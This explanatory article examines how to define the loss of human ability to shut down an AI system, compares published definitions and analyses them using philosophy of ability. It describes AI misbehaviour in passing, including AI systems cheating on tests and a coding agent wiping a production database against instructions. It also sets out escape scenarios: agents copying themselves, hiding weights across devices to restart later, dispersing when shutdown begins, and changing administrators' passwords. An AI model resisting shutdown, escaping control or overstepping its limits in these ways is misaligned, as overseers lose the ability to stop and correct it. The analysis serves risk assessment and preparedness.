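# Counterfactual definitions of losing the ability to shut down an AI system

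## What does it mean to define lost shutdown ability by a hypothetical attempt?

Under a counterfactual definition, people have lost the ability to shut down an AI system if a determined, well-resourced attempt to do so would fail, whether or not anyone ever makes one. The definition is counterfactual because it depends on what would happen if someone tried, not on what has happened so far. Engineers make the same kind of claim when they rate a bridge for forty tonnes, meaning that a much heavier lorry would bring it down, though no such lorry has crossed.

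Definitions like this matter mostly to people who assess the risk of loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two ways this could happen. People may passively cede control, or AI systems may actively undermine the measures that constrain them. In either case, much depends on whether anyone could still switch the system off.

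### What a shutdown involves

A stored AI model is a set of very large files containing its weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The weights do nothing until a computer loads them and begins to calculate, which engineers call inference. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself with software tools, needs more than weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete, working replica as the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software that lets the code run. Anyone who has all of these and enough hardware can start another copy.

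Shutting the system down therefore begins with stopping every running copy. For one copy on one machine this means ending a program, but commercial systems are harder to stop. *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, a post on the blog Second Thoughts, uses OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 as an example. OpenAI's engineers would have had to turn off the ChatGPT service and several interfaces for programmers, which ran in data centres around the world. Microsoft ran its own copies, so it would have had to act too, and both companies probably had uncatalogued experimental copies.

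A stopped copy can start again, so someone must also withdraw the computing power and access it would need. A cloud company can close accounts or cut the power to a rack of machines. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks an agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it needs to reach other services. How hard this is depends on where the copies are. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, call it relatively straightforward inside data centres but think it unclear whether it is possible once a system has spread widely across personal computers.

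That leaves the stored weights, for which "shutdown" can mean different things. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and shut a system down. A company that received an emergency order would also have to preserve the weights, so a shutdown under the bill would leave the company with at least one copy. That may not be enough for a system that nobody should ever run again.

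Deleting every copy of an AI model is hard. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the largest openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer disk and takes a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second. Ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips, and Barnett describes verifiable deletion, in which outsiders could confirm that no copy survives, as an unsolved problem. A leaked copy also doesn't need a giant data centre, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised processors to train can run on a cluster of only a few.

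In an invented case that combines these points, an AI agent is running without permission and exists in 40 copies. Thirty run at three commercial cloud companies, and eight run on rented servers in a country that does not cooperate. The last two are stored on disks that are switched off. Can the agent be shut down?

### Why risk analysts want a line

The distinction matters in practice because officials need to know which side of the line applies to decide which plan to fund. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates the two halves of a phrase from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), where regaining control is described as "either extremely costly or impossible". If recovery is extremely costly, governments need a response plan that covers whom to call, what to disconnect, and how to keep hospitals running in the meantime. If recovery is impossible,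 a response plan is useless, and the effort has to go into prevention.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, worry that without a usable definition, people may raise the alarm over minor misbehaviour and may also miss the early signs of something worse.

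Risk analysts have a further reason to focus on lost shutdown ability. They usually estimate how likely a disaster is by counting past ones, but there have been no catastrophic loss-of-control events, as Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. Without past cases, analysts often measure a surrogate end state, an intermediate outcome that stands in for the final harm, as nuclear analysts do with damage to a reactor's core. Lost shutdown ability is a natural candidate because it comes before mass harm and depends on things that engineers can examine piece by piece, such as where copies run and who holds the keys.

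### An event, a fact or a counterfactual

Definitions of when people have lost the ability to shut down an AI system come in three kinds. Under an event definition, the ability is lost when people try to shut the system down and it keeps running. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes close to this at the top of its five-level scale, where control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures are ineffective. The AI Kill Switch Act also includes an event among its triggers, because sabotaging or interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction counts as an incident that can lead to an emergency order.

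Events leave records, but a definition based on them can wrongly classify shutdown ability as either intact or lost. If nobody has yet tried to stop the 40 copies, the ability counts as intact, even if any attempt would be hopeless. If one cloud company closes one account and the agent keeps running elsewhere, the failed attempt counts as a loss of the ability, even though a joint effort the next morning might succeed.

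The worse problem is that operators may detect the danger too late. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that by the time operators notice an AI's escape attempt, the AI may already have code running on other computers. Somani and colleagues similarly argue that containment may not work if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring and, according to Axios, said the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Hours of warning matter because a one-gigabit connection can transfer a terabyte of weights about ten times in a day.

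People who learn from a failed attempt that they have lost the ability learn it too late to keep it. The attempt may also harm them if it shows a hostile system which methods its opponents will use. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) likewise argues that a measure of this risk is useful only if it predicts failures beforehand. Since nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, the study used simulated failures staged in contained environments.

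A definition based on observable facts can be applied without waiting for a shutdown attempt. It names a condition that someone can check without touching the system, such as whether it runs on more than a hundred independent machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a more dynamic version, in which an agent's survival becomes practical once new copies start faster than defenders take them down. Another example, from the AI Kill Switch Act, is a system gaining access to its own weights without authorisation.

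But these facts stand in for a judgement about how a shutdown attempt would go. A thousand copies in one company's data centre may be easier to stop than the two dark disks in the invented case, if nobody knows where the disks are. Whoever picks a threshold of 100 machines must have some reason to think that a hypothetical attempt against 101 would go differently from one against 99. The 40-copy agent could count as lost under a threshold of 25 machines but would not under a threshold of 100, and neither result reflects one country's refusal to help.

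A counterfactual definition makes that judgement explicit. People have lost the ability to shut the system down if an attempt would fail. This can be true before anyone has tried, and may still be false after a feeble attempt has failed. The definition does not show whether an attempt would fail. Barnett, who studies the related question of whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later wanted to, sees no clear "points of no return" and warns that people may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. An early answer is possible in principle, but someone has to work it out from evidence about the system, the machines and the people who would act.

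### The general form

"An attempt would fail" is still too loose to work with, because it leaves open whose attempt, with what, and how badly it must fail. Written out in full, the definition has eight parameters:

> Actor *A* has lost the ability to shut the system down at time *t* if an attempt begun at *t* with means *M*, information *I*, deadline *T* and cost ceiling *C* would meet success condition *S* with probability below *p*.

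If *P* stands for the probability that this hypothetical attempt would succeed, the condition is an inequality:

*P*(*A*, *t*, *M*, *I*, *T*, *C*, *S*) < *p*

The letters mean the following.

- *A*, the actor, is the person, company, state or group that makes the imagined attempt.
- *t* is the moment at which the attempt begins, and the answer may change from one day to the next as copies spread or defences improve.
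- *M*, the permitted means, are the actions that the actor is able and allowed to use, from closing an account to cutting off a region's electricity.
- *I* is what the actor knows at the start about the system, including how many copies exist and where they are.
- *T* is the deadline by which the attempt must have done its work.
- *C*, the cost ceiling, is the greatest damage that the attempt may do and still count as a success.
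- *S*, the success condition, is what must be true afterwards, for instance that no copy runs for a year after the deadline.
- *p* is the chance of success below which the actor no longer counts as having the ability.

Several of these appear under other names in work that does not use the formula. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people's practical capacity to intervene depends on whether they can observe the activity and identify its sources, whether the responsible actors have effective authority, and whether they can interrupt the relevant parts while essential functions continue. The first two conditions belong under *I*, authority under *A* and *M*, and the need to keep essential functions going under *C*. That list has no deadline, but Carlucci and colleagues include one when they define loss of control inside an AI company as the inability to constrain or halt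 changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm.

Whether the ability to shut down an AI system has been lost can depend entirely on who would make the attempt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a population of self-copying agents spread over many organisations' systems, where no single party can enforce a shutdown across all of them. Each organisation acting alone has then lost the ability to shut the population down, but all of them together might still be able to do it. The formula treats these two cases separately.

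The success condition, *S*, is ambiguous in a similar way. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, after which a system may survive but cannot operate freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before people restore the networks and power they cut. Containment can leave dormant copies. A system could hide its weights in pieces across consumer devices, together with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system once the emergency measures end. An attempt that achieves only containment would succeed if *S* requires containment, but fail if *S* requires neutralisation.

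Changing some of the variables has a predictable effect. More means, better information, a later deadline or a higher cost ceiling can only raise *P*, provided that the actor uses them sensibly, and a stricter *S* can only lower it. Raising *p* classifies more situations as "lost" without changing anything in the world. A loss of control is irrecoverable under this definition when no attempt of the specified kind would reverse it, so whether a loss is irrecoverable depends on how the variables are specified.

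In the invented case, the answer changes with how each term is set. If *A* is one of the three cloud companies, *M* is closing accounts on its own machines, and *S* requires only that no copy runs there tomorrow, the company can almost certainly do it. If *S* requires that no copy runs anywhere, the company has no chance. If *A* is all three companies and their government acting together, they can stop 30 copies, but the eight abroad keep running unless *M* includes a way to reach them, such as breaking into the rented servers. Suppose that analysts give such an operation a 70 per cent chance of stopping all eight within a month. The government then still has the ability if *p* is 50 per cent, but has lost it if *p* is 90 per cent. If *T* is an hour instead of a month, it has probably lost it at either value. Cutting the electricity supply around the servers might work faster, but a *C* that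 forbids endangering hospital patients could rule that out. The two disks make no difference if *S* concerns only the day of the deadline. If *S* covers the following year, they may decide the answer, and much then depends on whether *I* includes their location. These answers all hold for only one value of *t*, because the eight copies abroad could become eighty within a week.

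## Which published definitions rest on a hypothetical shutdown attempt?

None of the best-known definitions of losing control sets all eight parameters. Most name an actor and something the actor would have to achieve, and readers have to supply the rest. Some official wordings sound counterfactual but depend on actual events.

### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave one of the most explicit counterfactual definitions. They call an AI system prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as significantly as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and if that transformation would be unstoppable. A transformation is unstoppable if no group of people alive at the time could halt or undo it, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Changing the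 transformation's form does not count as stopping it.

People often fail to stop something because they disagree about whether it is dangerous, or because some of them profit from it. Critch and Krueger remove these obstacles by assuming that people suddenly agree, so an AI system that keeps running only because governments are quarrelling over it isn't prepotent. In the formula, their *A* is every group of living people up to the whole of humanity, which is the most favourable actor anyone could choose.

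In the invented case of the 40 copies, if everyone suddenly agreed, that would include the government that had refused to help, so the eight copies on rented servers there could be gone within hours. But agreement wouldn't give people new knowledge, so they still wouldn't know where the two disks were. A search of every building on Earth might find them within a year, but the definition has no deadline *T* for judging whether a year is too long and no cost ceiling *C* for judging whether such a search is acceptable.

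Prepotence depends on whether people can stop a system's impact, which can continue after the system itself is shut down. If AI-run industry changed the atmosphere beyond repair, the AI would have been prepotent even if engineers could then switch off every computer on the planet. The 40-copy agent would not be prepotent, even if nobody could ever shut it down, unless its effects rivalled those of the industrial revolution. Prepotence is therefore a poor test of whether people have lost the ability to shut a system down, although a better test could use the same form of wording.

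Critch and Krueger name several capabilities that might make a system prepotent. It might outdo the world's scientists and engineers combined, or copy itself and use up resources faster than civilisation could react. They compare the second case to a virus, which can kill its host without being cleverer. They also include skill at manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, which fits their definition less well. If a system's power rested only on people's trust, it would lose that power at once if people suddenly agreed to stop it. Manipulation could make a system prepotent only if people had already handed over so much that changing their minds no longer helped.

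Critch and Krueger also count it as a deployment when a system that is already running becomes prepotent. On their timeline, after a "transformative" system is deployed, humanity may still be able to reverse the change it causes. Once a system is prepotent, humanity can no longer reverse the change but might still steer it. If humans also cannot survive the system's effects, Critch and Krueger call it misaligned prepotent AI, and nobody can prevent extinction after its deployment.

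They also mention, but mostly set aside, a case in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every step but never does. A definition based on lost ability would not cover this case.

### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argued that people who plan their careers around reducing the risk from AI should care about the point of no return, when "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. That point could come years before AI systems take political control, and a plan that takes ten years to work is no use if it will be too late after five.

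Kokotajlo's examples don't involve a failed shutdown. In one, a developer has safely confined a superhuman AI, but nobody knows how to align it with human aims, and rivals are about to build their own. Switching off the confined system might be easy, but it would not solve the problem. In another, weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow AI down. In a third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

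Critch and Krueger's definition and Kokotajlo's can give opposite answers about the same situation. Sudden unanimous agreement would overcome both the political opposition and the ruined debate, so by Critch and Krueger's standard, humanity could probably still stop what was happening in those two examples. Kokotajlo's definition implies it is already too late, because the actor is a small group that has to persuade everyone else as they are.

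In the comments, one reader objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. For example, the moment when it becomes too late to stop a falling ball from hitting the ground depends on the strength of the net. A one-kilogram ball dropped from rest gains 9.8 units of momentum each second, so a net that can absorb 49 units is useless after five seconds, and one that can absorb 98 is useless after ten. The reader added that nobody could therefore use the point of no return to work out how strong a net to buy.

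Kokotajlo replied that the post had always defined the point of no return relative to a "we", meaning a group or even a single person whose current influence could shrink drastically. The reader had also suggested that a pessimist should place most of the loss in the past, since earlier generations had better chances to act. Kokotajlo answered that the definition rules this out because it measures loss against the group's influence today, so the point comes when most of that influence is gone.

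The reply answers only part of the objection. Naming a "we" fixes *A* and partly fixes *M*, because a group brings its present money, contacts and skills with it. But it doesn't establish how effective those means are, or whether the group could get better ones in time. It also leaves *I* open. Nobody knows what code would produce a safe AI, but another reader observed that if "could" is loose enough, there is hardly a point of no return, because someone could always type that code out.

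The readers also disagreed about whether there is a single "point". A takeover would happen on a particular day, but influence may decline over years. Kokotajlo's post had allowed for gradual loss, but the objector thought it treated this as an afterthought when it was the ordinary case. The formula fits both views because *P* can fall slowly, and it gives a date only when someone chooses a threshold *p* and notes when *P* drops below it. Kokotajlo uses the word "significantly" where that number would go.

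### Consensus definitions

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes two influential definitions. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models defines it as the risk that people will no longer be able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

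The 2025 report's wording implies a hypothetical attempt, since the only way to judge whether a path exists is to consider how someone might try to regain control and whether they would succeed. But the path must be "clear", and one may exist that nobody has seen, perhaps because nobody knows that all the copies depend on one supplier. Control would then be lost under the definition, even though a well-informed attempt would succeed. In the formula, this means setting *I* to what people actually know. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still uses the report's phrase.

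Stix and colleagues also found that the 2025 wording does not settle whether control is lost when people could regain it only with extreme difficulty and at great cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* replaced the phrase about a clear path with the condition that regaining control be "extremely costly or impossible", so control now counts as lost in that case. It apparently no longer counts as lost when there is an inexpensive way to regain it that nobody has thought of.

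The new wording includes *C*, but only roughly, because the definition doesn't specify how much cost is extreme or who would bear it. Gruetzemacher splits the phrase in two, which effectively applies the formula with two ceilings. Recovery is extremely costly if an attempt would fail under an ordinary ceiling but succeed when governments accept catastrophic damage, and impossible if it would fail even then. Gruetzemacher also argues that preparation can move a scenario out of the "impossible" category, for instance if energy plants have physical shutdown switches under human control. Recovery could therefore be impossible for one country but not for another facing the same AI system.

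All these wordings leave "control" undefined. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even long discussions of the subject seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and stress that one group can have control of a situation while another has lost it. The condition "outside of anyone's control" is therefore hard to meet. If the uncooperative government in the invented case can stop the eight copies on its territory whenever it likes, those copies do not meet it, even if the three cloud companies cannot stop them.

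The EU wording is closer to a pure counterfactual definition because it depends directly on an ability and explicitly includes shutdown. The word "reliably" is a rough version of *p*, so people who could shut a model down only by luck have already lost the ability in this sense. Unlike the *International AI Safety Report*, the Code has no condition about recovery, so people could lose control one day and regain it the next.

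The EU definition can therefore cover far more cases. Stix and colleagues point to AI systems that cheat on tests, and to a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The database incident was arguably a loss of control under the Code, because users could not reliably direct the system, but not under the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, because control was easy to regain. They assume that losing any one of the three abilities is enough. The EU definition could also mean that people must lose all three, which would exclude the database incident, since someone could presumably still have switched the system off.

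The Code also matters more in practice than most research definitions. It is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company that follows the Code has to assess and mitigate the risk of loss of control, and the choice between the two readings affects how much it has to look for.

### Definitions that depend on events or harm

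The *AI Action Plan* (2024), which Gladstone AI prepared for the US State Department, describes loss of control as a failure in which an AI system becomes so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". Like Critch and Krueger's definition, this concerns the system's impact, not whether it keeps running. But "all human efforts" could mean every effort that people might make, which would be counterfactual, or every effort that they actually make. If governments made one half-hearted attempt and gave up, the system would have escaped all human efforts in the second sense. The words "so capable" favour the first sense but don't rule out the second.

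California's law on large AI developers, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, is easier to classify. It lists a model "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user" among the kinds of behaviour that can make a risk catastrophic. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the definition also requires harm on the scale of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

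This concerns a possible future event. A model that evades its developer's control would meet the condition about evasion even if the police could seize every copy that afternoon. The duty to report incidents also depends on events. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must report a loss of control that results in injury or major property damage. They have 15 days from discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. In the invented case, the agent is already running without permission, so it has probably evaded its developer's control. If it hasn't hurt anyone or damaged anything, its developer would have no loss of control to report under that heading, even if no government could stop it.

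The definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, depends even more on behaviour. As quoted by Stix and colleagues, it can be met in any one of several ways, including breaking the operators' rules, working beyond the intended scope, or subverting oversight or shutdown mechanisms. An AI system that subverted a shutdown mechanism would meet the definition even if a technician stopped it a minute later by pulling out a cable.

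Barrett and colleagues apply a similar tradition from safety engineering to AI. Engineers first set limits within which a system must operate, and they count control as lost if the system goes outside them. A plant manager can use this method to learn that something has gone wrong and where, but not whether the emergency stop would work.

Stix and colleagues tried to get past disagreements over wording by looking at what 130 works on loss of control describe. They found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include engineered pandemics, a large war and disruption of critical infrastructure.

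From these they built a scale with three degrees. A Deviation does some harm and is relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction. Calling an event "possible to contain" is a prediction about how an attempt would go, so the lower two degrees have a counterfactual element. Strict loss of control is defined by harm, so an AI system that killed everyone and then switched itself off would qualify.

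The method behind the scale makes it hard to separate how much harm a system causes from how hard it is to stop. Stix and colleagues plotted each scenario by its severity and its persistence, which they define as how hard it is to prevent further harmful actions by the AI and to interrupt the process it has already set off. A shutdown helps only with the AI's further actions, because it wouldn't end a process already under way, such as an epidemic. But the scenarios had too little detail to measure persistence separately, so Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both axes, and the graph can't show a system that caused devastating harm but would have been easy to switch off.

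The boundaries between categories also depend on economic damage. Deviation ends at about $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, so none falls below this boundary. The extinction scenarios are the highest, at about $550 trillion. If the 40-copy agent were impossible to stop but did nothing worse than send junk mail, it would not fit any category. It would do too little damage for Bounded or Strict, and a Deviation is supposed to be easy to contain. Stix and colleagues say that their boundaries are not exact, and they left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. Sorting by damage is reasonable for officials who have to rank emergencies, but it doesn't show whether anyone can still turn the system off.

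### A definition applied to real companies

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that unauthorised agents could not have withstood a "high-priority effort by the company" to shut them down.

The table compares this wording with the others. It leaves a parameter blank unless the wording specifies it at least in part.

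| Definition | Hypothetical attempt? | Actor | What the actor must achieve | Other parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger, prepotent AI | Yes | Any group of living people, in full agreement | Stop or reverse the transformation | *t*: from deployment |
| Kokotajlo, point of no return | Yes | "We", people trying to reduce AI risk | Reduce the risk significantly | *M*: the group's present influence |
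| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Implied | Anyone | Regain control | *I*: the path must be "clear" |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Implied | Anyone | Regain control | *C*: less than "extremely costly" |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Humans | Direct, modify or shut down the model | *p*: "reliably" |
| *AI Action Plan* | Unclear | All humans | Contain the impact | None |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | None | None | None |
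| Stix and colleagues, Bounded | Implied | Not named | Contain the event | *C*: may be very high |
| Stix and colleagues, Strict | No | None | None | None |
| METR | Yes | The company concerned | Shut the unauthorised agents down | *t*: early 2026; *M* and *C*: "high-priority" |

No definition in the table includes a deadline for the shutdown to succeed. This is a serious omission for a system that copies itself quickly, because an attempt that would succeed in a month may be worthless if the number of copies doubles every day. The definitions also differ in who attempts the shutdown, from one company to all of humanity.

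METR's wording is the most specific about who would act and when, but "high-priority" is still vague. It could mean that a few engineers drop their other work, or that the company closes its data centres and loses a week's revenue. The finding also concerns a company dealing with agents in its own operations, which resembles the easiest version of the invented case, where a cloud provider closes accounts on its own machines. The finding does not show whether anyone could have stopped copies that had spread to other countries.

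METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers only 16 February to 16 March, and METR expected such agents to become substantially harder to stop within months. The published finding is also limited to the four companies that stayed, and any participating company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information.

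## Is being able to shut a system down the same as succeeding if one tried?

Under counterfactual definitions, saying that people can shut a system down means that they would succeed if they tried. Philosophers call the general form of this view the conditional analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), David Hume came close to this view in 1748, when he described liberty as a power to act or not to act as one chooses and said that everyone who is not "a prisoner and in chains" has it. G. E. Moore took up the idea in 1912.

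The conditional analysis requires success to follow from trying, which gives it an advantage over the view that people are able to do whatever the facts leave possible. *Ability and Possibility* objects to the latter view because it counts even an accident as proof of ability. An intern at a cloud company might mistype a command and delete every copy of a rogue agent. The facts leave this possible, but we wouldn't conclude from it that the company is able to stop the agent.

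Many philosophers nevertheless think counterexamples have refuted the simple analysis. Most of these counterexamples concern the ordinary meaning of words like "can" and "fragile", which a definition written for risk analysts doesn't have to match. Some reveal faults in a shutdown definition, but in others the simple analysis gives analysts the answer they need.

### The nearest world in which someone tries

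Nobody can check the sentence "if the government tried, it would succeed" by looking at what happened, because the government didn't try. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 gave the standard account of what makes such sentences true, using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Stalnaker considered the worlds in which the government tries and picked the one most like the actual world. The sentence is true if the government succeeds there. Lewis allowed several worlds to tie for most similar and required success in all of them.

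The two accounts give different answers when the result depends on luck. In the invented case of the 40 copies, analysts gave an operation against the eight copies abroad a 70 per cent chance of success within a month. If the operation succeeds in some of the nearest worlds and fails in others, then on Lewis's account it is false that it would succeed and also false that it would fail, so the government would neither have the ability nor have lost it. On Stalnaker's account one of the two claims must be true, but it is indeterminate which. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, accept this kind of indeterminacy in the case of Susie, a small child who rarely even hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye. An official choosing between a response plan and prevention needs a more definite answer, so the general form of the definition replaces the plain "would"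 with a probability and a threshold *p*.

"Most like the actual one" also leaves open whether the past may differ. Governments usually try to shut something down after they have found out about it, so a realistic story of an attempt would include investigators, warnings and a list of addresses. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls reasoning from a supposed event to the causes it would have needed "backtracking", and notes that it is sometimes out of place. It is out of place here because it would add knowledge that nobody has to the actor's information *I*. If the attempt begins at noon, everything before noon should stay as it was, and the government should start with whatever addresses it actually has, even if it has none.

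A version of the problem remains even then, because trying can itself require things that the actor lacks. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of Len, who is in a coma. Nobody can try to walk while unconscious, so in the nearest world where Len tries, he is awake and succeeds, even though the actual Len can't walk. Similarly, supposing that three cloud companies close their accounts in the same minute assumes that someone has already reached and persuaded three sets of managers. Critch and Krueger make this assumption deliberately when they imagine that everyone suddenly agrees. An analyst who wants to assume less about the actor should treat the attempt as starting with the first phone call, so that it includes the persuading.

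### Bad luck, good luck and ordinary nights

J. L. Austin's counterexample concerns a good golfer who misses an easy putt. The golfer surely had the ability to hole it. But the golfer did try, and no world is closer to the actual world than itself, so the nearest world in which the golfer tries is the actual one, where the ball missed. The conditional analysis then implies that the golfer was unable to hole the putt.

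Suppose that a company with a well-rehearsed shutdown procedure tries to stop an agent, but a power cut locks its engineers out of the building for the one hour that mattered. On the nearest-world reading, the company never had the ability to shut the agent down. This is a serious fault, because a counterfactual definition would turn into an event definition as soon as anyone made an attempt of the right kind, and one unlucky failure would be enough to show that the actor lacked the ability. A threshold avoids this problem. An actor whose attempts would work nine times in ten has the ability at a *p* of 80 per cent, even on the occasion when an attempt fails.

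By contrast, a lucky success can seem to show ability. *Abilities and Success* (Boylan 2019) describes a terrible darts player who hits the bullseye by a fluke. Afterwards, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it on that throw. Anthony Kenny had used a similar example to argue that someone who hits the bullseye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it lacks the ability. Both judgements are natural, but only Kenny's is useful for planning. A technician might stop an agent by guessing an administrator's password on the first try, but no government should have relied on that beforehand.

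One reply to Austin distinguishes specific ability from general ability. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player standing at the line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, but keeps only the general ability when miles from any court without a racquet. A defender of the conditional analysis can then say that it covers only specific ability. On this view, the golfer lacked the specific ability on that stroke but kept the general ability to hole such putts.

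The distinction between general and specific ability is more useful for shutdown than as a defence of the analysis. Mandelkern and colleagues treat general ability as a matter of what holds in a suitable share of normal situations. A cloud company that passes a shutdown drill under normal conditions has good evidence of general ability. But someone may have to stop an agent under abnormal conditions, perhaps after the agent has changed the administrators' passwords. The general form includes a time *t*, so it concerns specific ability, and the company could pass every drill and still lack that ability when it is needed. The EU's phrase about people being able to "reliably" shut a model down is probably closer to general ability. A regulator could accept drills as proof of general ability but should be slower to accept them as proof of specific ability.

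### An actor who cannot bring itself to try

Keith Lehrer imagined a person who is offered a bowl of small red sweets but has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. Nothing physically prevents the person from taking a sweet, so they would succeed if they chose to. But the aversion keeps them from making that choice, so they seem unable to take one even though it is true that they would succeed if they chose to.

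Christopher Peacocke proposed the extra condition that trying must be a realistic possibility, meaning one that people can't safely rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample in which a character's aversion is a passing mood. Trying was a realistic possibility because the mood might have lifted at any moment, but the character still can't take the sweet while the mood lasts.

A government might be unable to shut a system down even though it would succeed if it tried. Its engineers might be able to cut the power to every copy within an hour of an order, but no minister could bear to give the order. The conditional analysis, which treats being able to do something as succeeding if one tried, doesn't capture this problem because it assumes the attempt. A definition based on a determined attempt also excludes the problem, and whether it should do so depends on who the actor is.

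### When the attempt changes its target

Other counterexamples began as objections to a similar analysis of dispositions, the tendencies of things to respond in certain ways. On the simple version of that analysis, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Some philosophers treat an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries, though Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that this view has some of the same problems. A copy of an AI agent has a relevant disposition if it would stop when someone sent the stop command or cut its power.

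C. B. Martin's objection uses a device he called an electro-fink, which is attached to a live wire and cuts the current whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, so it is disposed to pass current to anything that touches it. But if something touched it, no current would flow, because the touch would remove the disposition. Philosophers now call a disposition finkish if it would vanish when put to the test. Lewis adds the example of a sorcerer who is fond of a fragile glass and would cast a spell to harden it the moment anything struck it. The glass is as fragile as any other from the same production line, but it would not break if struck.

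Lewis also answers the objection that such cases need magic or instant causation. Most dispositions take time to produce their effects, so a fink only has to act quickly enough to interrupt the process. An ordinary circuit breaker does this when it trips before a current has flowed long enough to electrocute someone.

An agent that disperses when an attempt begins is finkish in this way. Suppose the eight copies abroad watch for attempts to shut them down, and the government starts by having the three cloud companies close their accounts at noon. Sending the weights to a new server takes a little over two hours. If every copy, old or new, starts another in that time, there could be 32 copies by the time the government raids the eight servers at five o'clock. The eight copies were easy to shut down at noon and would have stayed that way if nobody had tried anything.

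Lewis repairs the simple conditional account of dispositions by holding the underlying property fixed. Roughly, something is fragile if it has an intrinsic property that, together with a blow, would cause it to break, provided it kept that property until the process finished. The sorcerer's glass counts as fragile because it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. Applied to the agent, the repair gives "if the copies stayed where they are, the attempt would succeed", which is true but would be disastrous to act on. The simple conditional, which implies that the noon attempt would fail, is the better guide to whether people can still stop the agent, because that depends on what the agent would do when they try.

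Another reason not to borrow Lewis's repair is that it requires the underlying property to be intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling who is dangerous to bother because he has a very big brother. Lewis argues that the dangerous disposition belongs to the brother, not to Willie. But a government's ability to shut down an AI system depends almost entirely on things outside the government, such as contracts with cloud companies, treaties and other people's passwords. Under an intrinsic test, most governments would never have this ability.

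The repaired analysis also allows one thing to have opposite dispositions at once, which Lewis calls surprising but unobjectionable. The dispersing agent would be disposed to stop if someone attacked it, because of its present location, and also disposed not to stop, because of its programming. That doesn't help officials who have to choose which plan to fund.

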